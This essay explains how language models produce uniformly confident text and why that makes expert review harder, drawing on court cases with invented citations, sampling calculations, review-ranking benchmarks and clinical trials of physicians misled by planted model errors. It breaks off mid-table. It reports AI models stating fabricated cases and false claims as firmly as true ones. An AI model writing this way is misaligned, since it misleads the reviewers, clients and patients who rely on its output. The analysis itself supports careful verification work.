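# Why language models' uniform confidence makes expert review harder, and how far calibration helps

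## How a language model expresses confidence, and what a reviewer needs from it

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that write text in response to requests. Physicians use them to draft summaries of patient records, lawyers to draft memos, and scientists to draft literature reviews. Some claims in these drafts are false, and a false claim often reads exactly like a true one, so the expert reviewing the draft has to find the errors with little help from the text. How much the reviewer can learn from the wording depends on whether it is related to the model's chance of being right, which in turn depends on how the model produces it.

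### How the text comes about

A language model writes in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far. The software picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer ends. If a draft legal memo so far reads "The limitation period is", the model might give "two" a probability of 0.94 and "three" 0.04. A line later, after "as the Court of Appeal held in", the probability may be spread over a dozen case names, with the most likely at 0.30. In both places the software writes one token and discards the probabilities. The sentence has the same form either way, so a reader cannot tell which choice was close.

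The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over a huge collection of text and adjusts it to predict each next token better. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) write the quantity that this training drives down as the average, over training documents, of

−Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the i-th token of a document and p is the probability that the model gave it after the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token that got 0.94 adds about 0.06 to the penalty, and one that got 0.30 adds about 1.2. Truth does not enter the formula. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, the training text has no labels that mark statements as true or false; the model gets examples of fluent language and nothing else. Spelling follows regular patterns, so large models rarely misspell. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern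 at all, and a model can still produce a date in perfect form.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. They attribute these errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, and warn against blaming word-by-word generation, since people also speak one word at a time.

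The second stage, post-training, turns the predictor into an assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind of answer they rated higher. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such methods reduce some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Many recent systems also write out intermediate steps before the final answer, generating them as tokens by the same process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits these steps with gains in mathematics, coding and science.

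OpenAI defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that a language model generates. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, prefer a narrower definition, under which only confident errors count and a suitably hedged false claim is a hypothesis. A reviewer has to catch a false claim whether or not it is hedged, so the broader definition suits review better. It covers two different kinds of error. Some claims contradict the material the user supplied, as when a summary adds an allergy that the patient's chart does not mention, and others contradict the outside world.

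Developers often add retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents or the web and puts the passages it finds into the model's input. The model then writes its answer from those passages, usually with citations. This gives the model access to facts it did not learn in training. It still generates sentences from token probabilities, which now also depend on the retrieved passages.

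### Three things that people call confidence

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Each reply, read alone, looks as if the model knew the date, but together they show that it favoured no particular date. People use "confidence" to mean both how sure a single answer sounds and how closely repeated answers agree.

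Internal confidence is how strongly the model favours an answer. Researchers estimate it from token probabilities or from agreement among repeated answers. Token probabilities are easy to obtain where the developer exposes them, but they apply to specific wordings, so "two years" and "24 months" split the probability even though they make the same claim. Comparing repeated answers by meaning avoids this problem. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) split an answer into its separate claims, draw 20 further answers to the same question, and have a second model judge whether each of the 20 supports each claim. A supporting answer scores 0, an opposing answer scores 1, and an answer with no bearing on the claim scores 0.5. Internal confidence in the claim is one minus the average score.

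Stated confidence is the number or grade a model gives when asked how sure it is. The model predicts this rating token by token, like any other text, and nothing forces a stated "90%" to match the probabilities behind the original answer.

Assertiveness is how sure an answer sounds from its wording alone. *MetaFaith* and *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) call it decisiveness, and the latter ties it to the hedges a reader hears, such as "possibly" or "for sure". It depends on the reader, which makes it awkward to measure. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had 467 Americans rate model-written explanations from 0 to 10. Liu and colleagues had a model do the rating and compared its scores with human scores for 800 texts. The correlation was 0.68, which is decent but too low to treat the two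 as interchangeable. Part of the difficulty is that readers differ substantially in how much doubt they take from the same hedge, as *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports.

An invented example shows how the three differ. A lawyer asks whether a client can still sue over an injury, and the model writes, "The claim is out of time. The limitation period is two years, it runs from the date of the injury, and the Court of Appeal confirmed this in *Harlow v Denton*." The lawyer then asks the model how sure it is of each point, a colleague asks it the original question another 20 times, and someone checks the answer in a library.

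| Claim | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Assertiveness | What the library shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The period is two years | 0.95 (19 of 20 agree) | 90% | 1.0 | True |
| It runs from the date of injury | 0.90 (18 of 20 agree) | 90% | 1.0 | False: it runs from the date of discovery |
| *Harlow v Denton* confirmed it | 0.30 (6 of 20 agree) | 90% | 1.0 | False: there is no such case |

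Only the first column of numbers distinguishes the fabricated case from the rest, and the lawyer would not normally see that column. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that in ordinary use, people cannot see a model's internal confidence and have to judge its certainty mainly from its wording. The example is plausible, since *MetaFaith* found that models wrote with near-total decisiveness even when they gave conflicting answers to the same question.

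The model could do better by matching its wording to its internal confidence, which researchers call faithful expression. Liu and colleagues score it as one minus the average gap between assertiveness and internal confidence. For the answer above, the gaps are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.70, and the score is about 0.72. If the model had written "possibly in *Harlow v Denton*", and readers rated the assertiveness of that hedge at 0.3, the score would rise to 0.95. The lawyer would then have a good reason to look up the case first. She would still have no warning about the starting date, because the model has high internal confidence in a wrong answer. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that faithful wording does not prevent them.

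Research papers differ on what counts as a model's confidence and what counts as its language. Yona and colleagues count a phrase like "I am 90% sure" as part of the wording, together with "I might be mistaken". Ghafouri and colleagues asked the model to state a score, rescaled it against known answers, and called the result internal certainty. A gap between "confidence" and "language" may therefore mean something different from one paper to the next.

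### Uniform confidence

A model shows uniform confidence when the way it expresses its claims is statistically independent of whether they are true. For every manner of expression e that occurs in its answers,

P(claim is true | expression = e) = P(claim is true).

Expression here means everything the reader sees apart from the content of the claim, including hedges, tone and any printed percentage. An experienced lawyer may well distrust case names more than time limits, but that comes from her own knowledge of where models go wrong, which doesn't depend on the model's tone.

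If an answer contains 20 claims, 4 of them false, and the model states them all with equal confidence, the reviewer can't tell from the wording which are more likely to be false. Each has a 20% chance. If the model instead hedges 5 claims, including 3 of the 4 false ones, a hedged claim has a 60% chance of being false and an unhedged one about 7% (1 in 15), so the reviewer knows to start with the hedged claims. Hedging 5 claims at random would make the prose look varied and thoughtful, but on average only one hedge would fall on a false claim, so a hedged claim would still have a 20% chance of being false, the same as under uniform confidence.

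Whether a model's hedges track its errors depends on which claims are counted. Suppose a model hedges every claim about drug interactions, where it is wrong 30% of the time, and asserts every claim about unit conversion, where it is wrong 2% of the time. Its hedges track error across all its output, but a pharmacist reading a page on drug interactions sees a hedge in every line and cannot tell from the hedges which lines to doubt. For review, the relevant claims are those in the documents the reviewer has to check, and preferably those within one document.

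The definition also doesn't require the model to use words as people do. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) suggest that a model could consistently write "perhaps" when its internal confidence is high. A reviewer who learned that usage could get information from it, provided the model's internal confidence tracked truth. Liu and Cohan tested 13 models for this kind of consistency and found that different hedges mostly went with nearly the same internal confidence.

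A model is uniformly confident when its tone doesn't vary with whether its claims are true. This differs from overconfidence, which means expressing more certainty than the model's record supports. A model that attaches 95% to claims that turn out right 80% of the time, and 70% to claims that turn out right 40% of the time, is badly overconfident, but its numbers are still useful because the claims with lower numbers are wrong more often. Uniform confidence is also separate from the error rate. If a model makes one false claim in a hundred and states them all with the same confidence, the error is very hard to find. A model that gets 40% of its claims wrong but flags every wrong one is tiresome to use but easy to check. Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user to please them, shifts the model's answer towards the opinion in the question. The model may state that answer firmly or timidly, whether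 or not its tone generally varies with truth.

A model that hedges every claim is also uniform under this definition, just like one that asserts every claim. Adding "it is possible that" to all 20 claims in the example leaves the chance that any given one is false at 20%. Yona and colleagues say that such a model "provides no signal". They give the example of a system that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The system is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy, but a reviewer can't use that confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones.

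A model that hedges everything is arguably more honest, and readers who did not know that models make mistakes will trust it less. A professional reviewer already knows that they do, so for her the blanket hedge is like the standing notice under a chat window that the system can be wrong. It may lead her to check more, but it does not help her choose what to check.

### Expert review

In expert review, a person trained in a field checks a draft's claims against something more reliable, corrects the draft and decides whether anyone may use it. A physician compares a discharge summary with the chart before the summary goes to the family doctor. A lawyer looks up the authorities cited in a brief and checks whether they support the argument. A scientist checks the sentences of a literature review against the papers they cite, or reruns an analysis. Editors review prose on any subject, often with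 less knowledge of it than the writer should have.

Reviewers checked drafts by juniors and contributors long before language models, and those drafts contained clues to where the writer was unsure. A trainee writes "couldn't find the original" in the margin, or is vague in the paragraph she did not understand. Yona and colleagues similarly say that patients trust doctors for distinguishing diagnoses from hypotheses, and do not expect them to know everything. A reviewer can also ask the trainee where a figure came from. A model will answer that question too, but its answer is newly generated text and may be no more reliable than the figure.

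The reviewer is accountable for the result because a model has no licence or reputation to lose. A lawyer who signs a filing must answer to the judge if it cites a case that does not exist. A medical board can take away a physician's licence, and a scientist's name is on the paper. Better models make errors rarer, but the person who signs is still responsible for the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current techniques lower failure rates, though not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. In May 2026, Yona and colleagues still found that the best models hallucinate on plain factual questions when they have no search tool.

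The reviewer needs a separate confidence signal for each claim in a document, and it should be lower where errors are more likely. Yona and colleagues describe one form this could take in long answers, a flag on a particular date or line of code, with the rest of the text left alone. They add that a number alone would not be enough, since a model can be uncertain because the question was ambiguous or because it lacks the fact. The lawyer with the limitation problem would handle these differently. She would call the client if the doubt is about which injury the client meant, and check the statute if it is about the starting date.

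## What a reviewer loses when every claim sounds equally sure

A reviewer who gets no claim-by-claim signal from a draft still has to decide where to spend her time. Triage means deciding which claims to check first, how closely, and when to stop. The argument that uniform confidence ruins triage has three premises:

1. Checking a claim costs time or money.
2. The review budget, meaning the number of claims or hours the reviewer can spend on checking, does not cover every claim.
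3. The wording of the draft does not show which claims are more likely to be false.

If all three hold, the reviewer can check everything and overrun her budget, or she can check part of the draft, chosen without knowing where the errors are. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026), who works for a New York appellate court, describes nearly the same choice for lawyers. He writes that a lawyer with no test results for her tool must verify everything or assume significant risk. He adds that she could instead decline the task, write the document without the tool, or give the tool only the parts she can easily check. But she has to choose these options before the draft exists, so they are little help to someone who already has a draft and a filing deadline.

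### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

In June 2025 Steven Feldman, the lawyer for a defendant called Affable Avenue, filed a brief asking the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss a trademark case. Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed him a list of the brief's errors. At least thirteen of the cited cases did not exist, and eight more existed but did not contain the words the brief quoted from them. Feldman later put the number of non-existent cases at 14 out of 60.

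According to Judge Failla in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, the lawyer then falsely told MacMull that he had already notified the court. When the court ordered him to explain himself, he sent a response containing a misattributed quotation, and while he waited for the hearing he submitted a further brief that cited another non-existent case. Under oath he said that he had not had time to go to the law library, where he could have used a commercial legal database. He had put the first brief through three rounds of review by AI programs but had never checked the citations himself.

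On 5 February 2026 Failla struck Affable's papers and entered default judgment, so the client lost without a ruling on its arguments. Its remaining remedy is presumably to sue its lawyer for malpractice, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026). In October the court also ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 to MacMull, the lawyer who had reported him. MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). The court accepted his rate of $575 an hour but took 10% off the fees, largely because Feldman practises alone and had limited means.

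Most lawyers who miss an invented case will not pay this much. Failla punished repeated filings and evasive answers, and she said explicitly that she did not object to the use of AI itself. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reports another Manhattan case, in which a lawyer had to pay $2,500 after filing two briefs with invented citations and failing to explain them coherently.

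### How well the premises hold

How much work a check takes depends on what the reviewer is checking for. Finding out whether a case exists is often quick. In the $2,500 case, the court said that a manual check would have exposed each fabricated citation "instantly". One of the citations in Feldman's last brief, 908 F.3d 49, leads to a page in the middle of a criminal appeal that has nothing to do with his argument. A lawyer commenting on *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, an article in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, argues instead that nobody can find a case that does not exist, and that it may take quite a while to be sure it doesn't. Both can be right, because a volume and page number takes only a moment to look up in a complete database, but an unreported decision is much harder to rule out, particularly for someone like Feldman, who had given up his database subscription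 because of its price.

Whether a cited case exists is also the easiest thing to check. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sort the errors they found in real court filings into five types: the case does not exist, the name and the reference belong to different cases, the page number is wrong, the quotation is not in the text, or the case does not support the point. A reviewer needs only an index to catch a nonexistent case, but to catch the last type she has to read and understand the decision. All eight misquoted cases in the Flycatcher brief would have passed a check for existence.

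Software could reduce the work of checking. In the same Princeton study, researchers planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs and had AI agents look for them. GPT-5, a model from 2025, found 84.4% of the errors when it could search legal databases, averaging 15.3 steps per excerpt. Its F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms, was only 55.0%. If both figures cover the same set of citations, about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, so a person would still have to do much of the checking. Newer models may do better. Feldman's three rounds of AI review did not remove the invented cases, and he suspected that the reviews had introduced some.

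The evidence for a tight time budget comes mostly from lawyers in trouble. In Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026), a law firm partner says he used Claude to draft a motion because of "tight time constraints". The Princeton study cites several other court filings in which lawyers give the same reason. These are excuses from people who had a strong incentive to make them. At two minutes per lookup, a lawyer could have checked that all 60 citations in the Flycatcher brief existed in two hours, so the second premise looks false for that check.

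The case for checking selectively looks much stronger for closer checks. If reading a decision takes twenty minutes, 60 decisions take 20 hours, and the brief also makes claims about the facts, the statute and the other side's argument. The load is also growing. The Princeton group gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting prompts and found that newer models cite more cases per document and choose less famous ones. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmarks, which had a median of over 500 citations each. For one version of GPT-4o, the median was 105. An experienced lawyer may recognise a landmark on sight but is less likely to know an obscure appeal.

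The Flycatcher filings contained clues that a machine had written them. The brief had two introductions that largely repeated each other, and the response to the court dwelt on the scribes of ancient Assyria. *Three Strikes and You're Out*, in The National Law Review, describes another case in which one filing still contained a line from the chatbot offering a "more coherent version of the text". Clues like these give the reviewer reason to distrust the whole document, but she can't use them to work out which citation is false.

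One clue in Flycatcher did point to a particular citation. Failla wrote that any reasonable lawyer should hesitate before citing a federal case from Washington, D.C. on a question of New York state law. That clue is in the content of the claim, and it takes a lawyer to notice it. So the third premise holds for how sure the draft sounds, but the reviewer's own knowledge still gives her some idea of where to look. However, Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of court cases with invented citations, says in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that no lawyer knows all past cases, and that the only way to know whether a citation exists is to check it. Legal citations are also easy to imitate because they all follow the same format.

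### What a blind sample finds

Suppose a partner at a law firm receives the Flycatcher brief before it is filed and has time to look up 15 of its 60 cases. Nothing in the text helps her choose which ones to check, so she picks at random. On average she finds 15 × 14/60 = 3.5 of the 14 invented cases and leaves 10.5 in the brief.

The chance that she finds none is the chance that all 14 are among the 45 cases she skips:

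(45/60) × (44/59) × … × (32/47) ≈ 0.01

She therefore has about a 99% chance of finding at least one invented case, which is enough to show that nobody checked the brief. But she still won't know where the others are. If she corrects only the ones she found and files the brief, about ten invented cases will go to the judge.

In a similar 2026 case in Louisiana, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft of a motion, according to The Straits Times. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge then found seven quotations that were misrepresented or missing from the cited decisions.

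The sample becomes less useful as errors become rarer. The table shows what 15 random checks achieve in briefs with 60 cited cases.

| Invented cases in the brief | Found on average | Left on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 1% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% |

The checks find, on average, a quarter of the invented cases in every row. A brief with one invented case is better than a brief with 14, but the checks will probably miss that one case, leaving the partner with no warning. To have a 95% chance of finding it, she would have to look up 57 of the 60. With 14 in the brief, 11 lookups would give her a 96% chance of finding at least one.

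She also learns very little from a clean sample. Suppose half of the briefs she receives contain one invented case and the rest contain none. After 15 clean lookups, the chance that this brief contains one falls only from 50% to 43%. If the bad briefs contained 14 invented cases each, it would fall to about 1%. Blind sampling is good at spotting terrible drafts but usually misses the one flaw in a good draft, and reviewers will see more good drafts with one flaw as models improve.

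Liu and colleagues at Princeton measured rates that cover much of this range. GPT-3.5 invented about 25% of its citations, or 15 in a brief with 60 citations. The best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%, or fewer than one. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, was back up to 6.57%, or about four. These rates are lower bounds because the study counted only nonexistent cases and references that belonged to another case.

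Williams objects to this kind of statistical reasoning. He argues that a generated document is a particular piece of writing and not a sample from anything, so a judgment about one output does not carry over to the next. That is a fair warning against trusting a tool because its last five briefs were clean. But the 60 citations within a single brief are a fixed set, so the arithmetic above applies to a random sample of them. The sample has to be random because invented cases may cluster in one part of the argument, and a partner who checks the first 15 citations could miss the whole cluster.

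She could find far more invented cases with the same 15 lookups if the draft's wording indicated which citations were doubtful. If the draft had hedged 15 citations, including 11 of the invented cases, she could check those 15 and find 11, leaving 3. A random sample of 15 finds 3.5 on average and leaves 10.5. In this example, uniform confidence leaves an average of 7.5 more invented cases undetected.

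### Why the likeliest error is not always the best one to check

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Is Not Review Value* that starting with the claims most likely to be false can waste a reviewer's time, though a reviewer with a good signal would presumably start there. In their example, two answers are wrong. One looks very suspicious, but to correct it the reviewer would have to work out what an ambiguous source covers. The other looks only moderately suspicious, but it contains a wrong number that she can replace from the cited table. If she has time for just one, she may get more done with the second.

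They score each answer by

review value = r × c × h / q

where r is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, c is how readily a reviewer could correct it from the available evidence, h is how much harm it would do, and q is what the review costs. They set c at 1.00 for a wrong number and 0.09 for a claim that stretches its source too far, and h at 1 and 2. With equal costs, an overstretched claim with a 90% risk scores 0.9 × 0.09 × 2 = 0.16. A number with a 60% risk scores 0.60 and goes first. A model's confidence, however accurate, supplies only r.

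To test the idea, the researchers built a benchmark from two public datasets, one of financial questions about tables and text and the other of scientific claims with evidence. From 120 facts they made 720 answers. Half were wrong in controlled ways, with a changed number, a reversed direction, an unsupported addition, a stretched scope or a mismatched conclusion. The other half were correct but written in a matching style, so that no method could succeed just by flagging answers that sounded a certain way. Each method then ranked the answers for review, and those below the cutoff went unreviewed.

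They measured the result in two ways. The first is the share of wrong answers that nobody reviewed:

wrong-answer exposure = wrong answers left unreviewed / all wrong answers

The second also counts a wrong answer as exposed if the reviewer saw it but could not repair it by a fixed rule:

exposure after repair = 1 − (repairable wrong answers reviewed / all wrong answers)

At a 20% budget, the reviewer sees 144 answers. Even if all 144 are wrong, 216 of the 360 wrong answers remain, so wrong-answer exposure can't fall below 0.600.

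| Ranking at a 20% budget | Wrong answers left unreviewed | Wrong answers left after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.800 | 0.911 |
| By risk alone | 0.605 | 0.881 |
| By review value | 0.600 | 0.716 |

The risk ranking and the review-value ranking both filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers, so they were about equally good at detecting errors. But the reviewer could repair only about 43 of the errors picked by the risk ranking, compared with about 102 of those picked by the review-value ranking. The benchmark also ranked answers by a self-confidence score, which found about 75 wrong answers, barely more than the 72 found by random choice. About 64 of those 75 were repairable, so the self-confidence ranking still left fewer errors after repair than the risk ranking did. Because the wrong answers came from deliberate edits, this result is weak evidence of how well a model's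 confidence tracks its own mistakes. It does show that the number of errors left after review depends heavily on which errors the queue contains.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the errors and set the weights for correctability and harm by hand, without measuring how people review. When they raised the two components of correctability by 0.2, review value lost its advantage over risk alone, leaving 0.888 of the errors exposed against 0.881. Under random changes of up to 0.2 in either direction, it still did better in 94.3% of trials. The main test also assumed that every review takes the same effort, a large simplification for work where one check takes two minutes and another takes an afternoon.

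The bigger problem for expert review is that the benchmark gives credit only for repair. A lawyer can delete a citation she cannot fix, and in Failla's view she must: "If Mr. Feldman could not verify a citation, he should not have cited it." The review-value ranking also left every stretched claim unreviewed in the run that the paper breaks down by error type. When errors are weighted by harm, it left more exposed than the risk ranking did (0.668 against 0.549). A stretched claim is the benchmark's nearest equivalent to a case that does not support the lawyer's point, and a lawyer would hardly want to leave all of those for last. A reviewer should still consider what she can do about an error as well as how likely it is, but a law office should not adopt the benchmark's particular weights.

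### Whether checking uses up the time saved

So far the draft has been free. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, asks whether it is worth having at all once the lawyer has paid for the checking. eDiscovery Today's *Verification-Value Paradox* (2026) gives his formula:

net value of AI = efficiency gains − verification costs

It is hard to dispute that the work of verifying a model's output should be subtracted from the efficiency it brings. Yuvaraj claims that any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to verify by hand, because lawyers owe the court honesty and accuracy. The net value to lawyers would then often be negligible. Above the Law quotes the paper's conclusion that the profession has "grossly overestimated" that value. Yuvaraj is more careful in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, where he calls the paradox a hypothesis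 and writes that the gains "may" become negligible.

A practitioner replies in Slaw that the paper has no new data and that nobody timed lawyers doing the work with and without AI. The practitioner adds that checking is part of a lawyer's job, since lawyers have always verified junior memos, expert reports and even partners' drafts. In the practitioner's view, a first draft of, say, 60% quality still saves time because editing is faster than starting from a blank page. The criticism about data is right, but the practitioner gives no timings for the 60% draft either.

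The disagreement depends on how much of the checking is extra. Say the tool saves a lawyer six hours of writing, and she then spends ten hours reading the cases it cites. If she would otherwise have worked from cases she already knew, she has lost four hours. If she would have read the same cases anyway to write the brief, the reading is not extra, and she has saved six hours. A partner who reviews a junior's brief is closer to the second situation, since she would have to check the draft whoever wrote it.

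Invented cases create extra work in either situation. A lawyer who finds her cases in a database seldom has to prove that one of them doesn't exist and then look for a real one to replace it. Uniform confidence adds to this work because a lawyer checking the model's citations has to treat the 46 real ones with the same suspicion as the 14 invented ones. A useful confidence signal would lower the verification term in Yuvaraj's formula, but only to the extent that her professional duties let her check some claims less closely.

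When a lawyer skips the checking, someone else ends up doing it. In Flycatcher, MacMull did it first, and then the judge. The court credited MacMull's investigation with saving it substantial time. He claimed $43,086.59, which at $575 an hour is at most about 75 hours of work, including the time he spent on the fee claim itself.

### When the rules require a check of every citation

Lawyers can object to triage because they have to check every case they cite. Failla held, following an earlier appeal ruling, that a lawyer must at a minimum read the authorities she relies on and so confirm that they exist. If she has to open all 60 cases anyway, a signal for choosing which 15 to open seems useless.

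The objection is right that the lawyer still has to check the citations, even if the model's confidence signal is very accurate. Suppose a model gives each of 60 citations in a brief a 99% chance of being real, and 99% of the citations it rates this way are real. If the errors are independent, a lawyer who filed the brief without checking it would have a 45% chance of citing at least one invented case.

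A signal can still help the lawyer decide which citations to check first. If she checks all 60 cases in random order and one is invented, she will find it about halfway through on average. If 14 are invented, she will on average find the first at about the fourth check, but the last only around the 57th. If she checks the doubtful citations first, she learns early whether the draft is worth correcting or should go back to whoever produced it. Order matters even more if she runs out of time. She should then ask for an extension or cut the unchecked citations, and it is better if she has already checked the most doubtful ones.

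A confidence signal can also help a lawyer decide how closely to check each case. Even if she must read every case, she still has to decide how carefully to compare each quotation with the original and whether to read the dissent. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, which Williams discusses, the right amount of verification depends on the tool and the task, and she can do less where earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. Williams complains that hardly anyone has such test results. Existing studies measure particular tools at single points in time, and the tools keep changing. A confidence signal tested on the same kind of document could fill part of this gap. The lawyer would still open every case, but she would spend her extra hour on the five holdings with the lowest confidence scores.

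No signal of this kind covers what the draft leaves out. Williams points out that a reviewer can check a false citation against the record, but nothing in the text shows that the model failed to mention a controlling decision. To find it, she has to repeat the research, which a lawyer can't do if she spends all her time confirming that 60 cases exist.

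## How professionals respond to confident wrong answers

A partner who looks up 15 of 60 citations at random already distrusts the draft, but many reviewers read a draft and form a view of the subject partly from it before deciding whether anything needs checking. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, where a professional follows wrong advice despite having information against it, and omission errors, where she fails to act because the system did not prompt her to. A lawyer makes a commission error if she files an invented case even though its reference looks odd to her, and an omission error if she never searches for a controlling decision because the draft doesn't mention one.

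### Two ways to get reliance wrong

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Reliance is appropriate when a person avoids both errors, but a person's overall acceptance rate can't show this. If a tool gives a physician 100 suggestions, 80 of them right, and she accepts 80, she may have accepted exactly the right ones, or she may have accepted all 20 wrong ones and rejected 20 right ones.

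To see which it was, researchers ask for an answer, show the advice, and then ask again. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, use two ratios that they take from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

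relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Neither ratio means much without the other, as four imaginary reviewers show.

| What the reviewer does when the advice contradicts her | Takes up right advice | Resists wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes her answer | 0% | 100% |
| Always copies the advice | 100% | 0% |
| Switches at random, one time in four | 25% | 75% |
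| Always picks the correct side | 100% | 100% |

The first three reviewers cannot tell when the advice is right, and for each of them the two ratios add up to 100%. A sum above 100% means the reviewer switches more readily when the advice is right than when it is wrong. Both ratios leave out cases where the reviewer and the advice are both wrong, which are probably the hardest errors to catch because nothing prompts the reviewer to look again.

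### The Lahore trial

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of how wrong advice from a language model affects physicians. The trial, sponsored by Lahore University of Management Sciences, took place in the summer of 2025 and included 44 physicians from several institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically.

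Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could all use the usual medical references, and the researchers also offered them recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. For 22 physicians, the recommendations were unmodified. For the other 22, the researchers planted errors in those for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the reasoning: the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

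| Outcome | Unmodified advice | Errors in three cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The raw gap is one group's average score minus the other's. The adjusted gap is a statistical model's estimate of how far apart the groups would be if they were alike in the factors the model accounts for. With only 22 physicians in each group, chance can easily make one group stronger. Suppose the group with the planted errors happened to contain better diagnosticians, who would have scored 2.4 points higher on the same advice. Their skill would hide 2.4 points of the harm, and adjusting for it would turn the raw gap of 11.6 points into 14.0. A model can also weight physicians or cases differently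 from a plain average, which matters if some physicians ran out of time. The adjusted figure isn't necessarily more accurate, since it depends on the choice of model. But *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's protocol and statistical plan, is dated 28 May, about three weeks before the trial started, so the researchers had less room to choose a flattering adjustment afterwards.

Both gaps average over all six cases, although only three contained planted errors. If the physicians did as well as the other group on the three clean cases, with the right top diagnosis 90.5% of the time, they must have been right about 62% of the time on the other three, a drop of about 29 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the drop among those who consulted it was about 41 points. These rough estimates suggest that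 the headline figure understates the effect of reading a wrong recommendation, but also that physicians who read one still often gave the right diagnosis.

However, the comparison group had good advice and no group worked without advice, so some of the gap may be help that the second group didn't get. If unaided physicians would have been right 75% of the time on the flawed cases, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 13 points, and the other 16 or so points of the gap came from right advice in the comparison group. We also can't calculate the two reliance ratios from this trial, because it has only final answers and none from before the advice.

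In a published reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a human colleague also harms reasoning. This is a good objection to calling the effect automation bias, because no group in the trial received the same wrong recommendations from a person. The result is therefore compatible with a human consultant misleading physicians just as easily. The objection matters less to someone reviewing a model's output, because the errors get past the reviewer either way.

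The main limitation for the question of uniform confidence is that the researchers varied whether the advice was right but not its tone. Physicians in either group could have read a recommendation that sounded entirely certain. To isolate the effect of confident wording, researchers would have to give some physicians a wrong diagnosis in confident language and others the same diagnosis with hedges, then do the same with right diagnoses. Hedges would help if they made physicians resist more wrong advice without also discouraging them from following right advice. A second Lahore trial added confidence signals, and researchers at Irvine have studied how lay readers judge a model's answers.

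### The dermatologists who kept their own answers

Küper and colleagues found almost the opposite of the simple deference to the machine that the Lahore result could suggest. Their experiment used advice from an image classifier, not a language model. They recruited 223 dermatologists, mostly through the professional association in Germany, with an average of 15.5 years of experience. Each dermatologist rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). They then saw the AI's rating on the same scale and could change their own. The researchers told everyone that the AI was 80% accurate, and they made it wrong on 5 of the 24 lesions.

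They also set the AI's marker at a random distance of 15 to 25 points from the end of the scale, whether the advice was right or wrong. The AI therefore always looked fairly sure, and its apparent confidence was unrelated to whether it was right. This is uniform confidence in the strict sense, expressed as a single number instead of prose.

| First answer and advice | Ended right | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
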